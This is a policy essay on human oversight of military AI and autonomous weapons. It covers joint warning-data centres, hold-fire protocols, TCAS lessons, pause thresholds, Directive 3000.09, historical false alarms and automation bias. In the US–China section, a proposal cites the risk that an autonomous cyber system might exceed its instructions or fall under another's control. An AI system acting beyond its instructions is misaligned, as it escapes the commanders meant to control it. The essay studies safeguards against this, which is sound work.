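In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin signed a memorandum on a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, to which both countries' early-warning systems would send data on missile launches. This data is more sensitive than a country's reports of its own shots. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (American Presidency Project, 2000) gives the purpose as preventing a launch in response to a false warning.

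Under the design, each side would supply processed data in "near real time, if possible", and officers from both countries would work the same shift and resolve anything ambiguous. The appendices, reproduced in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000), set a fixed report format that covered the time and place of launch, the type of missile, its direction, where and when its payload would land, and whether there was one launch or several. All times were in Coordinated Universal Time, to the nearest minute. That is precise enough for a missile that flies for half an hour, but in the naval encounter every event in the opening would be recorded at the same minute.

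To limit the risk to intelligence, the negotiators decided that reports would not identify the satellite or radar that supplied the data, and that the exchange would grow in phases. It would first cover the two countries' own long-range missiles and space rockets, then their shorter-range missiles, and finally other countries' launches. The two sides would test the procedures for up to 100 days before the first phase.

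*US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (Kozaryn, 1999) reports that the two defence ministers had already agreed in September 1999 to let Russian observers watch American warning data at a temporary centre in Colorado over the New Year, in case the "Y2K" date change caused computer faults. The centre worked, and the Federation of American Scientists describes the Moscow centre as its successor. Shared data can also reveal how well a country's sensors work. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the Colorado centre apparently observed Russian troops firing three Scud missiles into Chechnya, which would have shown any Russian officer present how well American satellites could see such launches.

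The Moscow centre failed over more mundane disputes about liability and taxes. The memorandum barred construction until the two sides had agreed on liability for damages. About a year later, Fox News reported, a Pentagon official said that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the building work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also lists liability among the reasons the centre was never built. A later agreement on launch notices depended on the same centre. *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000), from the Acronym Institute, describes this December 2000 memorandum, under which a computer-based notification system would operate from the centre.

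The plan called for 97 staff, of whom 50 would have been Russian guards and only 24 would have worked on the operations crews. The Colorado centre had avoided most of this by using an existing American base for a few weeks. Two navies that want to share alerts from uncrewed boats should likewise start with a data link between rooms they already have, and leave any joint building for later.

### Signals that run all the time

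Merchant ships already broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and aircraft do the same through a similar system called ADS-B. CNAS notes that each side can compare such broadcasts with its own radar. An uncrewed boat could broadcast its position, its next planned turn and whether its owner still has contact with it.

Announcing manoeuvres by automatic broadcast is the only provision that might have prevented the first shot. If the southern boat had announced its sharp turn ten seconds earlier, the northern boat's software might have held fire. But an attacker could also announce a harmless turn, so the broadcast alone should not make a boat less ready to defend itself. A broadcast that agrees with the radar track should extend observation by only a few seconds, and one that contradicts it should bring in an officer.

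AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them. In June 2021, false AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while both were in port at Odesa. Authentication would prevent outsiders from faking ships' tracks, but a navy could still report false positions for its own ships.

Navies will also object that constantly broadcasting a boat's position makes it easy to find. They can limit the broadcast to when the boat is close enough for the other side's radar to detect it anyway. The boat would then reveal little new information but still signal at the distances where a misread turn is dangerous.

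### A request to hold fire that an officer answers

The next provision is for sending a request, whereas the earlier ones are for sending information. When two uncrewed boats exchange fire, both navies' systems automatically send each other a coded message proposing that named boats in a named area stop shooting for a set time, such as five minutes. The exchange of fire itself must trigger the message because neither boat's software can determine whether the fight is a mistake.

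The southern computer checks the key and the time, then sounds an alarm. It shows the officer a map of the boats concerned and offers three prepared replies: accept, refuse, or wait one minute. Southern boats follow their existing rules until the officer accepts. If nobody answers, the request lapses and both sides receive notice.

If one screen shows everything, an officer who understands the fight after two minutes might decide within another minute. No foreign message directly controls a weapon, so a navy can accept this provision without trusting the rival's software, though it must trust its own. Any computer that reads messages from a rival gives that rival a way to attack it, so a small, separate machine should read the requests and be able to pass on only a few fixed codes.

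A rival could send requests to distract the officer, though a daily cap on requests would help against this. It could also ask for a pause while its own boats moved into better positions. The agreement could guard against that by requiring the proposing side's boats to stop shooting and turn away, which southern radar can check, before the officer has to answer.

### How aircraft agree in seconds

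Airliners already carry machines that coordinate a manoeuvre between two aircraft without waiting for anyone on the ground. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) signals the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to calculate how soon each could come dangerously close. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the timings above 20,000 feet. At 48 seconds before the closest approach, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" and looks for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", and the crew should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds.

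The two TCAS units must choose opposite directions. The first to choose sends its choice to the other over a data link, and the other takes the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice, so no person has to settle the conflict. According to the FAA, the units repeat their processing every second, so they can revise their instructions as the aircraft move. TCAS does not fly the aircraft, however, and on 1 July 2002 two aircraft collided after one crew did not follow its TCAS instruction, killing 71 people.

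A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were crossing at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. One Swiss controller, who was covering two workstations ten feet apart, noticed the conflict late and ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that the system said "climb", and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order. The Boeing's crew reported its descent by radio, but the controller had gone back to the other workstation. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after TCAS issued its instructions.

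German accident investigators blamed the late order, the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending, and incomplete and partly contradictory rules (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). The maker of TCAS called it a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller comes first. The Tupolev crew followed the controller, whose instructions its manual ranked above those of TCAS, while the Boeing crew followed TCAS, as its operator had trained it to do.

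A neighbouring German controller had seen the danger and tried to telephone Zurich three times, but maintenance had disabled the phones. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside his own area. A military channel needs an exception that lets any officer who sees two forces about to collide send a warning without first obtaining consent.

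MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, changed its rules in November 2003 to give a TCAS instruction precedence over a controller's. Japan had asked for this change after two of its airliners nearly collided in 2001. The investigators also recommended sending TCAS instructions to the controller's screen automatically.

The software also had a weakness, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) says European observers found in the part that reverses an instruction when one aircraft does not comply. Engineers proposed a fix in 2004, and the FAA's guide to version 7.1 lists better reversals among that version's changes. Each new generation must still work with the last, and ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* in effect admits a successor, ACAS X, on the condition that it can coordinate with older units.

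### A hold-fire that both systems follow

The most automated provision would copy this arrangement. If two boats exchanged fire, their systems would propose a hold to each other, confirm it, and stop shooting before any officer had looked at a screen. The hold would end after a few minutes unless people on both sides extended it. Mishra and colleagues mention targeting systems that can already pause an attack when sensors detect civilians or protected symbols, so stopping a weapon automatically is feasible, but making the stop mutual is much harder.

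In collision avoidance, one vehicle's manoeuvre usually helps even if the other vehicle does nothing. An aircraft that climbs is safer even if the other flies straight on. A ceasefire between two boats is different, because a boat that stops shooting while the other continues is worse off than before. Each boat therefore needs certainty that the other has agreed before it stops, and a link that may fail cannot provide it. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, and any further confirmation could also be lost, so no number of messages is enough. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

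The designers can only decide which side bears the risk and make it small. For example, a boat could stop firing as soon as it sends its confirmation and resume if it detects another shot at it. This might leave the boat defenceless for a second or two, which is tolerable against a machine gun but not against a missile that would sink it at once. A mutual hold therefore suits lightly armed boats and should never cover a crewed ship's missile defences.

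Neither crew at Überlingen could gain from a collision, but a rival at sea may want to use the hold to do harm. It could fire one damaging salvo, call it an error and rely on the hold to prevent return fire, or it could trigger a hold to immobilize the southern boats while its landing craft sail past. It might also provoke a hold just to study it. CNAS describes provoking an uncrewed system to learn how its owner programmed it. The hold should therefore stop only the shooting and leave boats free to move, report and block a channel. If one side's boats keep firing first, the other side should be able to suspend the arrangement.

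Both navies must also agree beforehand whether the machine's order or the officer's prevails. ICAO gave the machine's order priority because a pilot has no time to investigate and both crews want to avoid a collision. A navy will rightly insist that its officer can end a hold, but the officer's console should transmit "hold ended" to the other side before it releases the guns. Otherwise the other side's boats would be following an agreed instruction while their counterpart did the opposite, as happened to the Boeing. Crews on both sides need the same training, and both watch floors need to see immediately that a hold has begun.

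### The encounter again, with each provision

The encounter and the times below are invented. The times apply if the two watch floors have a direct line, each officer is allowed to order boats to stop, and the links work.

| Provision | Do the neighbouring boats join at 30 seconds? | First message reaches the southern watch floor | Earliest time both sides stop firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer writes the message | Yes | 8 minutes | 10 minutes |
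| Software drafts it, officer sends it | Yes | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Automatic alert | Yes | 10 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Continuous signals only | Perhaps no first shot; otherwise yes | 8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Automatic request, officer answers | Yes | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Hold that both systems follow | No | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

At one shot every two seconds, the first pair of boats could fire 90 times before an officer accepts a request, but only about five times before an automatic hold. Only the hold takes effect before the neighbours join. It also requires the most trust and fails worst under jamming, because one side's boats could stop while the other side's kept shooting. Jamming the automatic alert would only return the officers to the eight-minute message.

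The automatic alert gives the most benefit for the trust it requires. It brings the earliest possible ceasefire forward from ten minutes to four and gives neither navy any influence over the other's guns. Position signals at close range are a sensible addition because they might prevent the shot altogether. The automatic request saves only one more minute, but it would let two navies practise the keys, codes and replies that a mutual hold needs, with an officer still in charge of every gun. A navy can address the 30-second problem before any mutual hold exists, because its own rule for its neighbouring boats works whether or not the link to the rival does.

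## Setting the points at which a person must decide

A navy could set its own rule that the neighbouring boats stay out of a fight until an officer clears them to join. That rule is a pause threshold, and the officer's clearance is the human decision point.

Whoever writes a rule requiring a human decision has to choose the condition that stops the machine, the person who decides, how long the machine waits, and what it does if nobody answers. If the rule leaves one of these out, a programmer will have to settle it, probably without knowing that it matters.

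### Choosing the condition

A machine can stop only at a condition it can detect. Software can follow the rule "wait before a second boat opens fire" by counting, but "wait if the incident is escalating" requires a political judgement. Counts, positions, times and weapon types also don't depend on how the software interprets the rival's intentions. The northern boat's software got those intentions wrong when it interpreted a turn as an attack.

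The values below are invented, for a navy with small armed uncrewed boats.

| Condition | Sample rule | Who decides | Longest wait | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | No firing at a vessel that may have people aboard | Watch officer | 2 minutes | Hold fire and move away |
| Place | No firing in the rival's territorial waters | Fleet commander | 15 minutes | Leave the area |
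| Weapon | The gun may fire automatically, missiles may not | Fleet commander | 10 minutes | Missiles stay locked |
| Number of engagements | Only the boat under fire may shoot back | Watch officer | 5 minutes | Other boats stay out |
| Duration | Stop after 60 seconds of firing | Watch officer | 2 minutes | Break away, firing only if hit again |
| Nuclear relevance | No attack on missile submarines, warning radars or their communications | Head of government | No limit | No attack |

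A rule based on weapon type is the easiest to enforce, because engineers can lock a launcher until it receives a code. A rule based on location is nearly as easy, but a boat may be unable to determine its position if its satellite navigation is jammed, and it should then behave as if it were inside the restricted area. A rule based on target type depends most on how the software classifies the target. The sample rule therefore uses the phrase "may have people aboard", so that the system pauses when it cannot rule out that people are aboard.

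The rule about the number of engagements helps most in the naval encounter, where the damage came from the fighting spreading. Nuclear relevance is the hardest condition to write because some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and ordinary forces, and an attacker may not know which ones its rival depends on. A fixed list of protected targets is safer than relying on an automated boat or cyber tool to identify them.

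Every extra threshold also sends more requests to the same officer. If a bad night produces 30 requests in the first ten minutes, one officer has 20 seconds for each, which is how long the anonymous source in Gaza described spending on a target. Planners should simulate such a night and remove thresholds, or add officers, until each request gets the time it needs. They should exempt last-ditch defences such as the Phalanx gun from the thresholds.

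### Who answers, and what silence means

The person who decides needs to know what is happening and have the authority to act. Often no one person has both, because the watch officer sees the fight first but the fleet commander controls the missiles. A workable rule is for the watch officer to make every decision that keeps the incident small and refer up the chain of command only those that could widen it.

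The gravest decisions may need more than one person. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, warns that as machines replace soldiers, a single hack or illegal order at the top could misdirect much of a force. He recommends borrowing safeguards from nuclear command, including requiring more than one party to agree before force is committed. He expects commanders to resist this requirement because it limits them, but to readily adopt safeguards that protect their own control. A compromise is to let any one officer extend a pause but require two to end it when the next step is to fire a missile.

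The time budget sets the minimum pause. In the naval encounter, the officer needs five minutes to understand the fight, or two with an automatic alert, so a 30-second pause would be too short for an informed decision. The maximum depends on how long the boat, or whatever it protects, can survive without help. If the minimum is longer than the maximum, no pause will work at that point, and a person has to decide earlier, when setting the rules for the patrol.

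A rule that requires an officer's decision can have the opposite effect when the officer does not answer. If the machine resumes after five minutes without an answer, the officer can object but does not really decide, and a rival that jams the link can cause the escalation the pause was meant to prevent. If the machine stays stopped, a rival can disarm it by jamming the link. Passing the question to a deputy helps only if the deputy is on a different link. The best default is probably to block any action that would widen the fight without an answer, but to let a boat under attack defend itself.

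Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after a strike had killed the leadership, left the decision to people rather than the machine. According to accounts published after the Cold War, if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the links to the General Staff had gone dead, authority passed to a few officers in a bunker.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to stop or get an operator's input when it cannot keep to its commander's limits on time and area. This is the closest thing to a pause threshold in published US policy. The directive does not specify how long the weapon should wait for that input or how it should treat the lack of a reply, so each weapons programme sets its own rules.

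Some of its other requirements would make a pause more useful. The controls must show operators the system's status and which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. With an "operator-supervised" weapon, a person must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Software changes made after the first operational tests must be tested to confirm they have not weakened critical safety features.

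Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, again before fielding, and again if the algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. A supervised weapon that targets equipment rather than people is exempt if it defends a crewed ship or base against sudden or overwhelming attacks, or if it defends an uncrewed vessel. A patrol boat's gun, the sort of weapon that starts the fight in the naval example, could easily qualify, so the three officials might never review it. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2026 defence act, as summarised in AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to Congress, with the reason and expected duration.

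When the directive appeared, the Arms Control Association pointed out that it still did not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Congress may now write the phrase into law without defining it. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft defence bill in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. The directive could then cover software like Maven. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) considers writing the directive into law necessary but insufficient, because oversight may be ceremonial without more specific rules and accountability.

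### Nuclear use, cyberattacks and a shared definition

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) takes this as a sign of a growing international consensus. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks, call it a valuable first step with much work left to do. *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto 2026) says the Trump administration has rolled back the affirmation, but does not identify a decision that did so.

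The statement sets only one threshold, at the highest level. It does not cover the software that detects a launch, the model that recommends a response, or a conventional or cyber strike that blinds the other side's warning radars. A leader with four minutes to act on a machine's recommendation is formally in control, but may do little more than approve it. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that keeping a person in the loop has historically meant having someone verify and analyse what the nuclear command system reports, which requires more than approval. The Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states need to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

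In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed further thresholds in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in a US–China dialogue that informs official talks. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim would struggle to tell this from an attack the other government had ordered.

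Her rule would fill a gap, because Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber tools. However, the word "start" is hard to apply. Defensive software that traces an intrusion and disables the computer it came from may unintentionally disable part of a nuclear command network, and the software's owner will say that it started nothing. The rule would work better if it covered any automated action outside one's own networks. Software could then block and isolate at full speed within those networks, but would need a person's approval before acting on someone else's systems.

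Jiang's red lines would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. They would also protect energy, finance and health care. He also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed his or Sisson's ideas.

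Meaningful human control is a contested standard under which a person must understand, and be able to stop, a use of force. ARI, an American advocacy group, asks for an operator who approves each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Most governments could agree to that wording without changing what they do. A definition that both sides could apply would need numerical limits and specific rules, such as a minimum number of seconds per decision, a maximum number of decisions per hour, at least one source of evidence besides the machine's own conclusion, and no penalty for an officer who refuses approval.

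### When a pause pays

A pause helps when the alarm is wrong and someone notices in time, and it hurts when the alarm is right. Whether it is worth having depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the alarm is an error;
- q, the chance that a person catches the error during the pause;
- E, the loss from answering an error;
- D, the extra loss from delaying a right answer.

Without a pause, the force answers every alarm at once, and the expected loss from errors is p·E. With a pause, a person catches some of the errors, so the loss from the rest is p·(1−q)·E. But when the alarm is real, which happens with probability 1−p, the delay costs D. The pause is better if

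p·(1−q)·E + (1−p)·D < p·E,

which simplifies to

**p·q·E > (1−p)·D.**

The left side is the expected loss that the pause prevents, and the right side is the expected loss it causes. D has to include the chance that the person wrongly dismisses a real attack, since asking a person also creates that risk.

For a peacetime alarm with p = 0.9, q = 0.5, E = 100 and D = 20, the pause prevents a loss of 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45 and causes a loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so it is clearly worthwhile. For an alarm in the middle of a war, with p = 0.2, q = 0.3, E = 100 and D = 50, the pause prevents a loss of 6 and causes a loss of 0.8 × 50 = 40, so the force should answer at once.

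Nobody will know these values precisely, so it helps to check how far off they could be without changing the decision. In the peacetime case, the pause is worthwhile if more than about 29% of alarms are errors, while in the wartime case it is worthwhile only if more than 62.5% are. A staff that cannot agree whether p is 0.7 or 0.95 can still agree on a pause in peacetime, because both values are well above 29%.

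The formula also helps to set the length of the pause, because a longer pause raises both q and D. Suppose p is 0.5 and E is 100 for boats about to join a fight. A one-minute pause might give q = 0.1 and D = 5, for a net gain of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A five-minute pause might give q = 0.6 and D = 20, for a net gain of 30 − 10 = 20. By fifteen minutes, q might have risen only to 0.7 while D has reached 60, and the net gain falls to 35 − 30 = 5. The best pause ends soon after the officer understands the situation. An automatic alert helps the officer understand it sooner, which allows a shorter pause with a smaller D.

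### Two nuclear false alarms

On 9 November 1979 the screens at the US warning centre in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because a test scenario had got into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no missiles. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent President Carter an anxious message about the episode some days later.

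Pausing helped here because the officers could check sensors that the fault had not affected, which made q high. Six minutes also fit within a flight time of up to half an hour. During the pause, the forces took steps that would help if the attack was real and that they could reverse if it was not, which lowered D.

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system reported first one American missile and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had probably triggered the warnings. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, treated the report as a false alarm instead of passing it on as an attack. He knew the system was new, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and had no confirmation from ground radar. But he later admitted he had not been certain.

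Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov has become the model of the human in the loop, but he is an awkward model. He succeeded partly because he distrusted his equipment, and armies do not usually train officers to do that. Getto doubts that he would have succeeded with a modern system sending dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. Officers above Petrov might also have caught the error if he had not.

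We can learn more about p than about q from the two cases. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack on either superpower has been false so far, so p in peacetime must be very high. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.5, a pause is worthwhile unless delaying a response to a real attack does more than about 50 times as much harm as responding to a false warning. Nobody can estimate q from these two successes, though, because a failure might have left no one to record it.

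### Two shootdowns

The American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 in July 1988 after the ship's captain decided to fire. He had under four minutes to decide after the first report of a possible threat, and his ship was in a gunfight with Iranian boats at the time. The Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

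A pause for a person on the same ship to decide would have done little good, because the people there were mistaken about the aircraft. By the captain's own estimates, the formula would have favored firing, since he thought p was low and the harm from waiting would be a hit on his ship. The nearby commander who had judged the aircraft to be civilian could have raised q, but he kept quiet. Navies should therefore set p beforehand, from records of what flies in an area, rather than leave it to a frightened crew. Under a busy civil air route, the rule could require a second ship's opinion before anyone fires, if there is time to get one.

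On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It also found that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short delay would therefore probably have prevented the shootdown, even if nobody in the battery had spotted the error.

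Waiting was dangerous, because a missile of that kind could have killed the people in the battery. But p was higher than they assumed. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later counted 41,000 coalition sorties and about 60 Patriot units in the war. Friendly aircraft must have crossed Patriot screens millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen at some point. The board also found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

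A second shootdown, on 2 April, killed an American F/A-18 pilot after commanders had already added a safeguard. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that batteries were keeping their launchers on standby, which created a pause before they could fire. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered one battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The officer meant only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A control that ends a pause should therefore do nothing else, and it should be labelled with what the weapon will do next.

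### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Experiments on automation bias give some idea of q. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed the instruction about 65% of the time, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

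Professional experience did not prevent over-reliance on automation. In an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, every airline pilot tested in a simulator shut down an engine after a computer falsely warned that it was on fire. About two-thirds later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 people in nine countries on identifying aircraft with the help of an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-trust it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew more.

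The student result would put q at about 0.35 for wrong instructions. With the peacetime numbers, a pause would still prevent a loss of 31.5 and cause one of only 2. The pilots' result would put q at zero, and then a pause would only add delay, however often the alarm is wrong. The evidence available to an officer during the pause therefore matters more than whether the rule mentions an officer. Officers who see only the machine's conclusion are in roughly the position of the pilots, but those who can look at a camera image or call another ship can check that conclusion against other evidence.

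In a follow-up experiment, Skitka and colleagues also found that people who expected to have to justify their accuracy made fewer of these errors. Requiring an officer to write one sentence on why the alarm is genuine makes the officer look for a reason.

A navy can also measure q by inserting false alarms into training watches, much as airport security managers insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to see how many the screeners catch. If officers catch only one in twenty, the pause adds little protection, and the navy should redesign the screen or drop the threshold. The 1979 alarm showed why the test data must have no route to live weapons or to the national warning system.

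### Pauses in financial markets

Stock and futures exchanges have used automatic pauses for decades, and trading programs are among the few machines that already compete against each other at full speed. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell several percent within minutes and then mostly recovered. In 14 seconds near the bottom, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in the main stock index future, largely with one another, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then stopped trading in that contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had returned and the price began to rise.

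The five-second pause was too short for a person to analyse the market and decide what to do. It worked by breaking a loop in which each program was reacting to the others' sales. A pause might also work for boats that return fire only because the other side keeps firing, which is an argument for the mutual hold even where no officer could act in time. But the exchange halted only the futures contract, and some individual shares kept falling after the contract had recovered, trading for as little as a cent. A rule that covers only boats would likewise leave the drones above them operating.

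China's experience in January 2016 was worse. A new rule halted share trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. On 7 January it reached 5% within about a quarter of an hour, and 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule that night and said it had done more harm than good. Many traders blamed it for hastening the selling, because anyone who feared being locked in had a reason to sell early. Prices were falling for other reasons too, so the rule was probably not the main cause.

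A military threshold can create the same rush. If both sides know that all firing stops after 60 seconds, each has a reason to use its best weapons before then. Drafters can reduce this rush by tying the pause to who may join or which weapons are available, since neither favors the side that shoots fastest. They should also space thresholds far enough apart that officers have time to act on one before reaching the next.

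The comparison is limited because no authority can stop two navies at once, as an exchange can stop all its traders. A navy that waits alone may also lose its ships, while traders who wait lose at most money.

### The case against pausing

Hill and Gerras, of the US Army War College, make the most thorough argument that human decision points will fail in a major war. *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, named after a television comedy scene in which two workers cannot keep up with a conveyor belt, describes decisions arriving faster than people can handle them, with each delay making the next decision more out of date. People then start to approve recommendations in bundles, accept the machine's proposals unchecked, or change the settings so that fewer questions reach them. The armed forces can still claim that a person is in control, but they have lost both the machine's speed and the person's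 judgement. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli officer who felt he added nothing to the targeting process except "a stamp of approval".

The automation bias experiments support much of this, and no rule should assume that a tired officer with 30 requests is exercising judgement. But the objection concerns high-intensity war, with thousands of decisions an hour. Two rivals still at peace may reach a pause threshold a few times a year, and the officer then has only one question to answer. The objection is a good reason to have few thresholds and to accept that many will lapse if a full war begins. It also suggests locking the settings so that no one on watch can shorten a pause alone. INSS's *Losing the Loop* describes how human judgement moves from the moment of action into design and policy as autonomy rises. This has already happened for the fastest weapons, so the people who write the rules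 need the care and authority that the officer on watch can no longer use.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that stealthy and hypersonic weapons shorten the time between detecting an attack and being hit by it, perhaps so much that a president could not decide in time. They proposed that the United States develop an automated nuclear command system that could order a response based on decisions made in advance.

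They are right that requiring a human decision achieves little if the person is killed before making it. But retaliation does not stop missiles already in the air. If submarines can strike back an hour later, most of the deterrent survives the delay and D is modest, while E is the loss from a nuclear war that began by mistake. The argument for automating retaliation is stronger for a country that expects to lose its forces in a first strike, but such a country could protect its missiles better, or name successors who can give the order, before letting software give it.

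The objection that a rival could exploit the pause is the hardest to answer, because exploitation changes the numbers in the formula. Suppose a navy's boats wait five minutes before joining a fight. A rival that learns this can send ten boats against one, sink it and leave before the wait ends. As such attacks become more common, p might fall from 0.5 to 0.2 while D rises from 20 to 80. With q at 0.6, the pause would then prevent a loss of 12 and cause one of 64, so a rule that once reduced losses would now increase them.

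A navy can limit this by ending the pause automatically when an attack is too large to be an error, for example when weapons hit three of its boats within a minute. It can also let waiting boats move closer, load their weapons and track targets, so that they lose as little as possible if the officer clears them to fire. It should review p after every incident and shorten or withdraw the pause if its rival keeps testing it. It cannot get any restraint in return unless its rival adopts a similar pause and each side convinces the other that its own pause is real.

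## Obstacles to agreement, and the US–China incident channel of 2026

A navy can set rules for its own boats unilaterally, but a hotline, a mutual hold or an exchange of declarations requires a rival's agreement. Governments have several reasons to refuse, some of them good. The United States and China nevertheless agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, and their handling of it since then suggests which obstacles matter most.

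### Whether either side would give up speed

In July 2026 President Trump told reporters that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period", a remark quoted in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, according to AsiaOne. If both men are right, a government that requires its automated systems to wait for a human decision gives up the advantage it acquired them for. Neither government will adopt that requirement while it thinks the other might not.

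However, most of the proposed measures, such as an agreed form, a staffed line or an automatic alert, would not slow weapons down. Only pause thresholds and mutual holds would, and they apply mainly to peacetime incidents. Speed matters most in a war, when both sides would probably drop such rules anyway. Rivals have also accepted limits on their conduct during an arms race before, as the US and Soviet navies did in 1972.

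Whether two navies would keep to a pause depends on what each could gain by breaking it. Suppose each navy gets 3 points if both wait, 1 point if both rush, and nothing if it waits while its rival rushes. If rushing while the rival waits is worth 4 points, each navy does better by rushing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no agreement will last without some punishment for breaking it.

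Now suppose rushing against a rival that waits is worth only 2 points. If q is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is worth 3q and rushing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so waiting is better when q is above 50%. This is a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it expects the other to.

The first salvo of a war between two fleets is probably a prisoner's dilemma, because the side that strikes first may win outright. A skirmish between patrol boats looks more like a stag hunt, because sinking a few uncrewed boats is worth little compared with avoiding a war. Negotiators should therefore start with an agreement on patrol boats. They should also pair any pause with disclosure, because each side needs reason to think that q is high.

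### Whether a safety net encourages risk

Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for warships and aircraft to stop operating close to other countries' territory. Some analysts say Beijing believes a working hotline would only encourage more of these operations.

A hotline would have to cause many more encounters to cancel its benefit. Suppose two navies have 20 dangerous encounters a year, each with a 1% chance of growing into a serious clash, which means one clash every five years on average. If a hotline halves the chance to 0.5%, there would have to be more than 40 encounters a year before clashes became more frequent. Incidents fell after the 1972 agreement, which is somewhat reassuring, though that agreement mainly governed how ships behaved.

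This reply only partly meets Beijing's concern. Fear of an accident may help discourage American patrols near China, so a hotline could lower the total risk and still leave China with more foreign ships off its coast. China would then have made most of the sacrifice for the lower risk. The United States could offer something in return, such as a minimum distance for uncrewed craft or advance notice of certain patrols. Washington is unlikely to agree to give notice, because it holds that its ships need nobody's permission to use international waters, but a minimum distance would be a smaller concession.

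AI companies might also take more risks if a government channel exists to limit the consequences. Al-Sayed warns that a channel between states can hide safety failures for which the developer is responsible. Domestic fines or liability would address this better than leaving the other government uninformed.

### Suspicions about the other side's motives

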